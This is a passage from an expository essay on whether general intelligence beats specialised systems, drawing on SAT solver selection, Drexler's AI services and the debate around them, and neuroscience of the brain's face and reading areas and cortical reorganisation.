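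The specialists still have different strengths for a selector to exploit. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the main track, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400 formulas. It was far ahead on formulas with a solution, but it was not among the top three on those without one, where it solved 154 and the leader solved 161. Building a selector also still takes knowledge of the subject. *GraphBench* (2025) reports that the best methods use features designed by hand, and it offers solver selection as a test for neural networks that could learn their own features.

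### Two solvers and two types of formula

In an invented example, solver A takes 1 second on formulas of type X and 1,000 seconds on type Y, and solver B takes the reverse. The table shows the average time in seconds for several ways of using them.

| Method | Type X | Type Y | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1,000 | 500.5 |
| B alone | 1,000 | 1 | 500.5 |
| Selector, right 95% of the time, 2 seconds to decide | 53 | 53 | 53 |
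| Selector, always right, 2 seconds to decide | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B in alternation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A for 1 second, then B | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

On an even mix, the 95% selector is more than nine times as fast as either solver alone. The one case in twenty where it picks the wrong solver accounts for 50 of its 53 seconds. On type X alone, A is still much faster than the selector, and would be faster even than a selector that never made a mistake.

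Alternation switches between the two solvers many times a second, so each runs at half speed. It requires no judgement, and here it beats both selectors. With *N* solvers it takes at most about *N* times as long as the best one, which is a good guarantee for two solvers but a poor one for many. Suppose that, on each formula, one of seven solvers needs 100 seconds and the other six run to a limit of 1,200 seconds. Alternation takes 700 seconds. A selector that takes 2 seconds to choose and is right 95% of the time averages 157 seconds, counting each wrong choice as 1,200.

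The method in the last row does best on the even mix and matches A on type X. It works this well only because we know that one second is enough for A on type X, but SATzilla's short runs at the start rely on the same idea.

### What choosing costs in theory

Two results limit the penalty for choosing among many candidates. One concerns a learner that chooses repeatedly. Hedge, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, starts by giving each of *N* experts an equal weight. In every round it picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Each expert then receives a loss between 0 and 1, and Hedge multiplies that expert's weight by $e^{-\eta\,\text{loss}}$, where *η* sets how quickly the weights respond to losses.

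The weights add up to 1 at the start. If the best expert has a total loss of $L^*$ after *T* rounds, the weights still add up to at least $e^{-\eta L^*}/N$, which is that expert's own weight. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, shows that a round in which Hedge's expected loss is *ℓ* multiplies the sum of the weights by at most $e^{-\eta \ell+\eta^2/8}$. So if Hedge's total expected loss is *L*,

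$$\frac{e^{-\eta L^*}}{N}\le e^{-\eta L+\eta^2T/8},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad L-L^*\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The best choice of *η* is $\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, which gives a regret of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\ln N}.$$

For 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, this is about 152, or an average of 1.5% of the maximum loss per round. With 10,000 experts, the average rises to only 2.1%.

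This guarantee is limited because it compares Hedge only with the best single expert over all the rounds. On the even mix of X and Y, the best single expert is A or B, at 500.5 seconds, and Hedge may do no better. Hedge could get close to one second only if some of the experts were rules that examine the formula, such as "use A if there are more than four clauses per variable, otherwise B". After each round, Hedge also needs the result that every expert would have had. With solvers, that means running all of them on every formula, which is the computation that selection was supposed to avoid.

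The other result is about making one choice and keeping it. Goldblum and colleagues, who argued that real data are compressible enough for one learner to handle many problems, point out that a person who examines some data and picks a suitable model is also a selector. They ask what happens if a program instead uses cross-validation to choose among 100 million models, with 20,000 validation examples. The danger is that the winner was merely lucky on those examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its true error rate exceeds its validation error rate by at most

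$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where *n* is the number of examples and *P* is the share of prior belief given to each model, here $10^{-8}$. For 99% confidence, Goldblum and colleagues report a gap of less than 3.4 percentage points. Their printed formula gives 2.4, and the figure of 3.4 results if one leaves out the 2 in the denominator. The published claim is still true, but the cost is lower than they state.

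The chosen model might also have outscored a better model that did badly on the validation examples by chance. By the same formula, this adds at most about 1.1 points to the gap, again with 99% confidence. The chosen model is therefore at most about 3.5 points worse than the best of the 100 million, with 98% confidence, which is a modest loss of accuracy when choosing among so many. But the procedure takes a lot of computing, and Goldblum and colleagues call it impractical. At one second per model, training them all would take more than three years.

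### The selection argument

These results support the reply that a general system can choose or build the specialist. The argument has three premises.

1. For each problem the system meets, a good specialist exists or the system can build one in time.
2. The system can recognise which specialist to use.
3. Recognising, building and switching cost little compared with the work itself.

If all three premises hold, a general system does nearly as well as the specialist on every problem. SAT is a favourable case, but even here each premise sometimes fails.

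There may be no suitable specialist to choose. About 32% of the formulas that Xu and colleagues collected were not solved by any of the seven solvers within the time limit, so a perfect selector among those seven would have failed on them too. Xu and colleagues dropped these formulas from their data, so the percentages above make every solver look better than it would on the full collection.

The system may choose the wrong specialist. When SATzilla predicted that a handmade formula had a solution, it was wrong 40% of the time. In SAT, such a mistake usually only wastes time, because anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting it into the clauses. Alternating between two solvers works for the same reason, since one can wait until either produces an answer that passes the check. If two medical programs give different diagnoses, there may be no such check available at the time, and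 a doctor who runs both must still decide which diagnosis to trust.

The overhead may also be large. Computing the features took about 3 seconds for a random formula but more than 14 on average for an industrial one. For 19% of industrial formulas, it reached the 60-second limit, and SATzilla then used its backup solver. The delay matters when a specialised solver could finish in a second, though hardly at all when a formula takes an hour to solve.

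Even when every premise holds, a program that selects among specialists can at best tie with a specialist on that specialist's own problem. It returns the specialist's answer and takes the specialist's running time plus its own overhead. The same is true of a language model that calls a chess engine. SATzilla could beat March_dl04 on random formulas, supposedly one of March_dl04's strengths, only because different random formulas suit different solvers. On each formula where March_dl04 was the fastest solver, SATzilla could not finish sooner.

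Someone who wants many kinds of problem solved would rather have the whole collection of specialised solvers, with its selector, than any one of them. This is true even though the specialised solvers do all the solving, which an advocate of specialisation could reasonably count as support for their own view.

### Drexler's services

SATzilla chooses from a fixed set of solvers. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler describes a collection that can add to itself. His "comprehensive AI services" are a large set of systems that each perform some task, such as translating text or designing aircraft parts. One of these services develops new ones when someone needs a task done that no existing service performs. Drexler calls the whole collection a model of general intelligence, although no single agent in it has to be able to do everything.

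Drexler's argument that this is feasible assumes that advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks step by step. Those tasks include AI research and development, so AI will automate them too, and the automated research will produce the remaining services. The conclusion follows, but the premise already assumes that AI can eventually do everything people do. Drexler adds that AI could reach that point without putting every ability into one system. He separates learning a task from performing it, and sees little reason to include the machinery for developing new AI in a finished translation program.

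Drexler's services can draw on broad knowledge. He thinks a translation service could benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, since people write about all of them. Such a service is still narrow, because it only translates, but training it would look much like training a general system. His proposal is therefore weaker support than it might seem for the view that a system should learn only what belongs to its task.

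In *Comments on CAIS* (the abbreviation is Drexler's), the AI researcher Richard Ngo finds it plausible that separate services will be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything. But he doubts they can compete with a unified system in the long run, for three reasons.

- Many tasks do not divide neatly. While writing his reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he does not see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the essay.
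- People use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it is probably more efficient to build them once, in one system.
- Combining services to do something new seems to require a broad understanding of the world, so the part that coordinates them would itself have to be very capable.

The last of these is a serious problem for anyone who takes SATzilla as a model for general intelligence. Its selector can be a weighted sum of a few dozen features because every solver takes the same kind of input and gives the same kind of output. A selector that receives "help me save my company" needs a lot of knowledge about companies before it can pass on any part of the job. Drexler allows for services that coordinate other services, but the coordinating service then has to solve the same problem.

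The economist Robin Hanson discusses several of the replies in *How Lumpy AI Services?* and is more sympathetic to Drexler. He quotes Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who expects services to come first because structured systems need less computing. But Shah also expects a single system trained from end to end to outperform them at most tasks once somebody can build it, and he cites computer vision and language processing as fields where this had already happened. Peter McCluskey, another critic, suspects that modularity matters less in machine learning than in ordinary software, and adds that a cure for cancer might arrive hours or months later if people had to divide the work and check each part.

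Hanson thinks the critics and Drexler disagree about how large an efficient service is. Economists ask a similar question about when a company should make something itself and when it should buy it from another company. Making it tends to be better if the work needs close coordination with the company's main decisions, or if a contract for it would be hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson notes that people have often overestimated how easy it is to build huge firms and large unstructured programs, and he suspects the critics are making the same mistake about AI.

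His comparison is useful because it allows the answer to differ from task to task. The "contract" for a SAT solver need only say that it takes a formula and returns a solution or a proof that there is none, so it is easy to hand the task to a specialist. Nobody could write such a contract for the part of Ngo's mind that kept hold of Drexler's ideas. But an analogy with firms cannot show how many valuable tasks are of each kind, and neither Hanson nor the critics he quotes measured this.

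### Does a selector with modules count as general?

SATzilla has modules and a selector but does only one kind of task, so it is narrow, even though people can translate many other problems into SAT. Drexler's collection would be general if it works as one system. A phone with a thousand apps does a thousand things, but its owner is the selector who decides which app to open. If a program on the phone took any request and opened the right app, the phone would be general too.

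Some people use the word "general" to mean more than this. The forum post *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, which its author labels "exploratory and unconfident", contrasts two hypotheses. The compact hypothesis is that some efficient methods work across real-world problems and are not collections of narrower methods. The ensemble hypothesis is that no such methods exist, and a general intelligence has to select or generate a narrow method for each kind of problem.

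The post argues that AI can improve faster if intelligence is compact, because getting better at predicting one thing then makes a system better at predicting many others. If intelligence is an ensemble, the system has to learn each field separately, so progress is slower and investment in it is less rewarding.

A commenter under the post objected that the ensemble hypothesis covers two very different kinds of system. One has a fixed set of special methods and can do little beyond them. The other makes new special methods as it needs them. The commenter thought this distinction mattered more than the one between compact and composite systems, because improving how a system makes its methods can help it in every field. The post's author replied that he had mostly imagined a system that makes new methods, but he thought improving this process would mainly help the system learn new fields faster,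 not make it more accurate in all the fields it already knew.

The commenter's distinction is more useful for judging generality. A fixed collection of a thousand modules can perform many kinds of task but may be unable to perform a new one. A system that can build the missing module has a general method as well as a wide range of abilities. Drexler's claim depends on the service that develops other services, because without it his collection would only be a larger SATzilla with more varied solvers.

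The post's main evidence for the ensemble hypothesis is the human brain, which has specialised areas and develops new circuits with practice. The author admits that this is weak evidence about what is possible, because evolution might have produced an ensemble early and then been unable to move to a compact design.

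## The brain's face and reading areas

The best-known of these specialised areas is a small patch on the underside of the brain, usually larger on the right than on the left, that responds strongly to faces. Neuroscientists have argued for three decades about what it does and whether people are born with it. A second area nearby responds to written words. Nobody is born able to read, so this area has helped researchers study how such specialised areas arise.

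### The fusiform face area

In *The fusiform face area*, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) scanned 15 people looking at faces and assorted common objects, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In 12 of the 15, part of the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, was significantly more active for faces than for objects.

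On its own this would be weak evidence. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and if 20,000 of them each have a one in 1,000 chance of seeming to prefer faces, about 20 will do so by luck. Kanwisher and colleagues therefore used the first comparison only to mark a candidate area in each person, and then ran new tests on that area alone. They tested people in groups of five, and compared faces with things that share some of a face's other properties:

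- scrambled versions of the same two-tone faces, which have the same amounts of light and dark;
- houses, which also form a single category with many similar members;
- human hands, which are also parts of a living person;
- hands again, but with a matching task that made people attend closely to both kinds of picture.

The area responded more to faces every time. Kanwisher and colleagues concluded that its activity could not be explained by attention, a general response to living or human forms, or telling apart members of one category. They tested only five people, but many laboratories have since found the area by the same method.

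*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes artificial networks trained only to reproduce the activity of particular brain areas. The network fitted to the face area was better at telling faces apart than the networks fitted to other areas.

### Damage and electrical stimulation

Scans show where activity rises during a task, but an active area may contribute nothing to it, so injuries are more informative. People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, can see that something is a face but can't tell whose it is, and may recognise their own family only by voice, hair or clothes. Halgren (1999) notes that the injuries that cause it usually include the rear part of the fusiform gyrus.

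In 1997 Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described the opposite case, C.K., a man who had great trouble recognising objects after a head injury but recognised faces normally. Psychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation. C.K.'s case makes it unlikely that one system recognises both faces and objects, with damage showing up first in face recognition simply because faces are harder, since he kept the supposedly harder skill and lost the easier one. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* warns that even double dissociations can mislead when they rest on single injuries, so other kinds of evidence are helpful.

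In *Face recognition in human extrastriate cortex*, Allison, Ginter and colleagues showed faces, cars, butterflies and scrambled pictures to 24 patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons. In small regions of the fusiform gyrus and a neighbouring gyrus, faces produced an electrical response that the other pictures did not. Passing a current through these regions often left patients temporarily unable to name familiar faces.

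Later cases suggest that this is a problem with seeing rather than with names. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues reported a patient who, during stimulation, saw his doctor's face change into somebody else's while other objects looked much the same. In 2017 Gerwin Schalk and colleagues reported another, who saw parts of a face appear on a box and a ball.

The area does not work alone, however. *Neural computations in prosopagnosia* examines PS, a woman with an unusually pure case of face blindness after brain injury. Compared with other people's, her brain activity was more like the early layers of an artificial vision network and less like the later ones. Yet earlier scans had shown that her right fusiform face area still responds to faces, because her injury lies elsewhere in the pathway. The face module is therefore better thought of as a series of connected areas, where damage to one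 can make an intact one useless.

### Faces or expertise?

The psychologist Isabel Gauthier thinks the area does more than recognise faces. On her account, it helps us tell apart similar things that we are expert in, and nearly everyone is expert in faces. We usually need to recognise a cup only as a cup, but we recognise a face as a particular person, and we practise this all our lives. *The Quest for the FFA led to the Expertise Account* (Gauthier, 2017) defends this view in reply to Kanwisher.

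If Gauthier is right, a birdwatcher's face area should respond to birds. Her team tested this with 8 bird experts and 11 car experts, who had about twenty years' experience on average. In the right face area, bird experts responded relatively more to birds and car experts relatively more to cars. Among 12 of the participants, those who were better at telling birds apart, relative to cars, also tended to respond more strongly to birds relative to cars (the correlation was 0.82 for bird experts and 0.75 for car experts). However, the correlations appeared in only one of two tasks, and faces still produced the largest response. Expertise accounted for about a third of the difference in response between faces and ordinary objects.

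*Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* lists similar findings for chess, cartoon characters and "greebles", invented figures that volunteers learn to tell apart in the laboratory. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* raises the possibility that the fusiform face area responds to greebles because they look a bit like faces, rather than because people have become experts.

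Patients again provide a more direct test. If all visual expertise depended on the area, people with face blindness should be unable to become greeble experts. But in 2014 Constantin Rezlescu and colleagues trained two people with severe face blindness from brain injury, and both learned greebles as well as healthy volunteers did. However, other reports describe a face-blind birdwatcher who could no longer identify birds and another patient who could no longer tell makes of car apart. These cases are weaker evidence than those in which a patient lost one skill and kept the other, because an injury large enough to destroy one skill can easily damage a neighbouring one.

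Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), in *The fusiform face area*, argue that face perception has its own network in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and that few if any other functions use it. Evidence from patients favours something close to this view, but the area also responds to birds and cars, so "few" is safer than "none". Kanwisher and Yovel's account and Gauthier's both imply that the brain contains a specialised part. They differ over how broad its speciality is, and Gauthier's also requires the speciality to come largely from practice.

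### Built-in modules or a universal learner

Jacob Cannell's essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) compares two views of the brain. Evolutionary psychologists favour the view that the mind is a collection of programs, each evolved for a problem such as recognising faces or watching for predators, and that learning mostly supplies these programs with data. In Cannell's view, only the machinery of learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits are innate. The cortex starts as general-purpose material and acquires its modules through learning. The basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, learn to pass information between these modules, and so act as the selector.

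Cannell argues partly from the size of the genome. It has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, and he puts the brain's connections at about 100 trillion. That leaves one bit for every 17,000 connections, even if the genome did nothing else, so genes cannot specify the connections one by one.

This is a good argument against a detailed innate program for every skill, but a module can begin with much less. With Laplace's rule, two small numbers, 72 heads and 26 tails, were enough to set a strong starting expectation about the coin. Similarly, a short genetic instruction could give one patch of cortex a head start with faces. Cannell's estimate that the adult mind is "99.999%" a cultural construct has no calculation behind it, and the genome argument doesn't supply one.

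### Learning to read

Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so a brain area specifically for reading could not have evolved. Yet literate adults have one, the visual word form area, close to the face area in the left hemisphere. It lies in roughly the same place in readers of very different scripts. Damage there can leave people able to write but unable to read fluently, even when the writing is their own.

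In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults, of whom 10 were illiterate, 22 had learned to read as adults and 31 had learned as children. The better someone could read, the more strongly the word form area responded to writing. Most of the changes appeared even in people who had learned as adults. In good readers, the same area responded slightly less to faces.

A weaker response in one part of the brain does not mean worse recognition, so that last result need not be a case of negative transfer. Jeroen van Paridon and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 97 people of similar background who ranged from illiterate to fully literate. The readers were better at recognising objects and faces, even after the researchers adjusted for general ability and familiarity with tests. People who learn to read may differ in other ways that these adjustments miss, but there is no sign here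 that they lost one visual skill by acquiring another.

Comparisons between adults can't show what the word area did before a person learned to read. In a study published in 2018, Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues therefore scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year at school. A response to words appeared within the first few months, as the children learned their letters. The earlier scans showed that the future word area had responded weakly to pictures of tools. It kept this weak preference and developed a stronger one for words. Responses to faces in the left hemisphere stayed largely stable, and those in the right hemisphere grew more in the better readers.

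A larger study of 29 children, by Marisa Nordt and colleagues (2021), did find a loss. Over several years, responses to pictures of limbs shrank in some of the places where responses to words and faces grew. The two studies covered different ages and periods, so learning may first use spare cortex and only later displace something else. Neither showed that children became worse at recognising limbs.

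Reading thus shows that a specialised area can come from learning. But the area forms in nearly the same place in everyone, which is hard to explain if the cortex starts out completely blank. In 2016 Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children at five, before they could read, and again at eight. The long-distance connections of each child's cortex at five predicted where the word area would be at eight. The brain seems to start with wiring that makes one patch best suited to words, perhaps because that patch receives detailed visual input and has links to the language areas.

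### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Faces are a harder case than words, because primates have been looking at them for millions of years. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported on three monkeys raised without seeing faces, by human carers who wore welding masks. Monkeys normally develop several patches of cortex that respond most strongly to faces. These three did not, though they developed patches for other categories and had a normal basic map of the visual field. Unlike ordinary monkeys, they also looked more at hands than at faces.

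Arcaro and colleagues proposed that no innate template for faces is necessary. Young monkeys look a great deal at whatever matters to them, usually at the centre of their vision, and the cortex that handles central vision comes to specialise in it. Their result shows that experience is needed either to form the face patches or to maintain them, so the patches could still exist in some form at birth and deteriorate without use.

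Other evidence makes a small head start more likely. Yoichi Sugita reported in 2008 that monkeys with no experience of faces preferred pictures of faces when they first saw them, which conflicts with what Arcaro's group observed. Human newborns also look longer at faces. *Visual Neuropsychology in Development* suggests that older structures beneath the cortex direct a baby's gaze to faces, and that seeing them trains the cortex. If so, babies inherit a tendency to look at faces rather than a fully formed module for recognising them.

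Some selectivity may even arise from the architecture, without learning. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* explores how units that respond most strongly to faces can arise in artificial networks whose connection strengths are still random. In 2020, Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues found that people born blind have a face-selective response in the usual part of the fusiform gyrus when they feel 3D-printed faces with their hands. They had never seen a face, so the response probably came from wiring they share with sighted people, together with whatever they had learned by touch.

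### Rerouted and deprived cortex

If cortex is general-purpose material, an area should be able to do another area's work when given that area's input. Researchers tested this in newborn ferrets by redirecting nerve fibres from the eye into the auditory pathway. In the adult animals, the auditory cortex had patches of cells that responded most strongly to lines at particular angles, as visual cortex does.

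In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur tested whether ferrets could see with an auditory cortex that had been rewired to receive visual input. They trained the animals to respond in one way to lights and in another to sounds. After they destroyed the normal visual pathway on the rewired side, the ferrets still gave the correct response to lights processed on that side. When they also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets lost that ability.

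Cannell takes the ferrets to show that auditory cortex "can become visual cortex", although he grants that it works less well than the original. A commenter under his essay objected that the same areas do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and that damage to them causes specific disabilities such as face blindness. Cannell answered that damage to hardware also destroys any software it has learned, so specific disabilities fit both views. He is right, since injury can destroy the ability to read, which is certainly learned. But he overstates the evidence when he calls the ferrets, together with blind people who navigate by echoes and similar cases, "decisive" against complex innate circuits in the cortex.

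Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue in *Against cortical reorganisation* that a brain area has taken on a new function only if it receives a new input, performs a computation it does not normally perform, and thereby affects behaviour. The ferrets' auditory cortex had a new input and a new map of line angles, but the behavioural test only required the animals to detect a light, not to judge the angle of a line. Auditory cortex normally detects signals anyway. The original experimenters had suggested that the primary sensory areas all perform similar operations, whichever sense the input comes from.

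This explanation both supports and weakens Cannell's case. If hearing and vision begin with the same operations on different data, part of the cortex does use a general method. But the ferret experiments can't show that any piece of cortex could do any job. Makin and Krakauer point out that nobody knows what would have happened if the fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex, whose structure is quite different.

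Blind people's use of visual cortex is the best-known natural example. It becomes active when they read Braille, and in one experiment magnetic pulses over it doubled the number of reading errors. Makin and Krakauer doubt that this shows a visual area turning into a touch area, for several reasons:

- Magnetic pulses affect areas beyond the one at which they are aimed. In the Braille experiment they also did more harm over visual cortex than over the touch area for the reading hand, which is suspicious if the task is still mainly one of touch.
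- Most of the changes are in higher visual areas, which respond to touch and sound in sighted people too. Sighted people who learn to read Braille by touch also activate the visual word form area.
- Areas tend to keep their speciality. A region that prefers pictures of bodies in sighted people responds in blind people to bodies that they recognise by touch.
- Some children, aged up to 12, have gained sight when surgeons removed cataracts that they had had from birth. They could see something immediately and were subject to ordinary visual illusions, which would be surprising if other senses had taken over their visual cortex.

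Experiments on deaf cats fit the same pattern. The cats were better than hearing cats at locating objects at the edge of their vision. When researchers temporarily cooled an area that normally locates sounds, the deaf cats lost this advantage, while hearing cats' vision was unaffected. Cooling the primary auditory cortex made no significant difference to the deaf cats' vision in such tests. The area that normally locates sounds seems to have kept its role in locating things, but with more visual input.

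Makin and Krakauer conclude that reorganisation, in which a brain area acquires a truly new function, "does not exist". Elizabeth Saccone, Mengyu Tian and Marina Bedny argued the opposite in 2024. They accept that many areas keep their speciality in blind people, but point to visual areas that respond to the grammar of sentences, which has no obvious visual counterpart. They think the same initial wiring can lead to different functions, depending on experience. Makin and Krakauer think experiments on such complex tasks are too open to other explanations.

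In 2000, Roy Hamilton and colleagues described a woman, blind from early life, who could no longer read Braille after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides, although her sense of touch seemed normal. This is strong evidence that she needed visual cortex to read Braille. But the damage was too extensive to show which areas she needed, or whether they did anything that the same areas don't do in a sighted reader.

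The two sides disagree less than the terms "pluripotent" and "does not exist" suggest. Both accept that wiring limits what an area can learn and that experience changes how people use it. Reading shows that not every specialised area evolved for its present job, but the word area appears in a consistent location, so the cortex must have some plan.

### The multiple-demand network

A brain made only of specialised areas, such as those for faces and words, would have trouble with a task that none of them covered. The leading candidate for a general-purpose part is what the neuroscientist John Duncan calls the multiple-demand network, a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes, towards the front and top of the brain. In 2013 Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher scanned people during easy and hard versions of several tasks, such as arithmetic, remembering locations and ignoring misleading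 information. In each person's brain, the same small regions were more active during the hard versions of very different tasks. Some of these regions lay right beside areas that respond only to language.

Greater activity might only reflect effort, so damage is again the better test. In 2018 Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 people with brain injuries. The more damage a person had to the multiple-demand regions, the larger the loss in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Damage to the language areas did not predict this loss, but it did predict difficulty in producing words quickly, which damage to the multiple-demand regions did not. Some patients with frontal damage also show what Duncan calls goal neglect, in which they can repeat an instruction correctly but fail to act on it.

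Duncan thinks the network divides a complicated task into simpler steps and directs the rest of the brain to each in turn. That makes it partly a selector, but a far more capable one than SATzilla's. The network's importance for unfamiliar problems supports Richard Ngo's suspicion that whatever coordinates many specialised services has to be very capable itself.

Computer programming, like reading, is too recent for the brain to have evolved to do it. Anna Ivanova and colleagues found in 2020 that people who read computer code rely mainly on the multiple-demand network, and much less on the language areas. So people do not always develop a dedicated brain area for a new skill, even when they practise it. This may be because programmers usually start later and have less practice than readers. The mental work of reading code may also vary too much for one fixed routine to be useful.

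### A network that divided itself

Researchers can train an artificial network on faces alone and compare its face recognition with that of other networks, a version of an experiment that nobody can run on a child. Dobs, Martinez-Trujillo and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained one network to recognise 1,714 people's faces, a second to recognise 423 kinds of object, and a third to do both. All three had the same architecture, and the researchers did not reserve any part of the third for faces.

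The network trained only on objects and the one trained only on faces were each poor at the other's task, so the two tasks need different features. The network trained on both did about as well at each task as the network trained for that task alone. Dobs and colleagues damaged this network to find out whether it mixed the two tasks throughout or kept them apart.

The network processes an image in successive layers, each made of filters that respond to particular patterns. Dobs and colleagues ranked the filters in a layer by how much face recognition worsened without them, then ranked them again by the effect on object recognition. They switched off the top fifth of one ranking (about 100 of 512 filters in the last of these layers) and tested both kinds of recognition.

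Three invented results show how to read such a test. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the undamaged network scores 80 on both tasks.

| | Without the top face filters | Without the top object filters |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks share filters | Faces 40, objects 40 | Faces 40, objects 40 |
| Tasks share filters, faces harder | Faces 20, objects 60 | Faces 20, objects 60 |
| Tasks use separate filters | Faces 20, objects 78 | Faces 78, objects 20 |

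The later layers of the actual network behaved like the last row. Removing the face filters severely impaired face recognition but had little effect on object recognition, and removing the object filters did the reverse. Face-blind patients and C.K. show the same double dissociation, but in the network the researchers could choose exactly where to do the damage. In the early layers, the two tasks shared most of the filters.

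"We didn't build anything face-ish into our network," Kanwisher says in MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*. She thinks the brain has a separate face system "because that is what an optimized solution looks like". The experiment supports her first claim more than her second. It shows that ordinary training finds a divided solution, but it doesn't rule out an undivided one that works equally well, since Dobs and colleagues did not force a network to keep the tasks mixed and measure how its performance changed. They also found some separation for other visual categories, to varying degrees, so faces are not unique.

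A network can develop something like the brain's specialised areas from varied images alone, without labels to indicate which distinctions matter. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes a network trained only to tell each image from every other image. Some of its units came to respond most strongly to faces, others to bodies, scenes or words, and switching off different groups of these units impaired the recognition of different things.

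### Modules and narrow systems

The network of Dobs and colleagues developed specialised parts internally without an engineer planning them. Goldfeder and colleagues, who had made an exception for general systems that do this, can fairly claim the result as support for their view that competing tasks do better with some separation. The result supports the case for a general system at least as well, because one network learned both tasks with little or no loss of accuracy. However, the network may have had capacity to spare with only two tasks. On the argument from finite resources, we should expect trouble when there are far more tasks than the network can give filters to, and this experiment did not test that many.

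The brain is evidence that a general intelligence can contain specialised parts, and that learning can make them. It is not evidence that a separate narrow system would do better. To infer that, one would need a brain of the same size and upbringing that had only ever worked on faces. The face area is not a separate system of this kind and could not recognise anybody on its own, because it depends on earlier visual areas that also serve reading and walking downstairs, and on the rest of the brain to attach a name and a history to the face.

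In 2018, Jonathon Phillips and colleagues compared four narrow face-recognition programs with people on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The best program was about as accurate as trained forensic face examiners, and better than most untrained people. It had learned from far more faces than any examiner meets in a lifetime, so we can't tell from this comparison how much it benefited from being narrow and how much from having more data. The most accurate judgements came from combining the program's score with one examiner's.

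## Detecting cheats: the evolutionary argument for specialised reasoning

Specialised mechanisms may handle some kinds of reasoning as well as visual tasks such as recognising faces and reading words. Some psychologists believe that natural selection produced one for catching people who accept favours and never return them. They also argue that evolution could not have given us a mind that relied mainly on general reasoning.

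### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the idea of a mental module its modern form in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). In his strict sense, a module works fast and automatically, responds to only one kind of input, and cannot use most of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after you have measured them, so the part of vision that judges length does not use what you know about it.

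Fodor limited modules mainly to perception and language. He thought that deciding what to believe could not be modular, because any fact may turn out to matter. A detective looking for a stolen necklace may need to know about train times, hay fever or the price of gold. This makes it hard to explain how a mind finds the relevant facts without going through everything it knows, which Fodor called the frame problem.

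Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, extended the idea of modules to reasoning in general. Villena (2023), in *Massive Modularity*, quotes their description of the mind as "a confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers". Fodor called the extended theory "modularity theory gone mad". Many of its supporters no longer require a module to be closed to information from elsewhere in the mind, only to be specialised for some function. Villena objects that nearly every mental mechanism would then count as a module, which makes the theory easier to defend but much less informative.

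### Why selection might favour specialists

Cosmides and Tooby argue that a general mechanism would have no single standard of success. A creature that learns by trial and error has to know what counts as an error, and this depends on the problem. For example, it is good to share food with a sister but bad to have children with her. In *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, they give the example of dung, which people should avoid but on which a female dung fly should lay her eggs, so neither species could work out the right response from the dung alone.

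They also argue that a general mechanism would face too many possibilities. Even with ten things to do each minute, there are a million possible courses of action over six minutes, and most would not help anyone survive. A specialised mechanism can ignore nearly all of them.

Finally, they argue that specialised mechanisms would outcompete a general one, because "a jack of all trades is necessarily a master of none". If two problems need different solutions, one solution for both should work less well than two separate ones, so natural selection should favour animals that have both.

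Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, states this as a law: "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". He infers that there can be no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that such intelligence will not appear just because computers have enough transistors. He thinks intelligence grows by adding different programs, each an "idiot savant" that is brilliant in its own field and useless elsewhere.

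The rule fixed at 73% heads fits this law, because it did well on its own coin and terribly on a coin that rarely landed heads. But Laplace's rule did reasonably well on both, so the law does not hold for every program that can learn. Tooby does not apply it to a whole mind either. He says a bundle of savants can become competent in more and more areas, although some blind spots will always remain.

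The bundle needs a way to decide which program to run, and Tooby admits that this is hard. Halfway up a cliff in the Sierra Nevada, he felt his terror of falling conflict with his need to keep climbing to safety. In his theory, evolution supplies both the specialised programs and the mechanism that chooses between them, so the theory is a version of the selection argument.

### Surviving and outcompeting

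Wheeler and Atkinson, in *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, point out that an evolutionary account of the mind has to meet two requirements. Their Minimal Requirement is that the proposed design could solve all the problems our ancestors needed to solve, since our ancestors survived. Their Darwinian Requirement is that it also outperformed every competing design actually present at the time.

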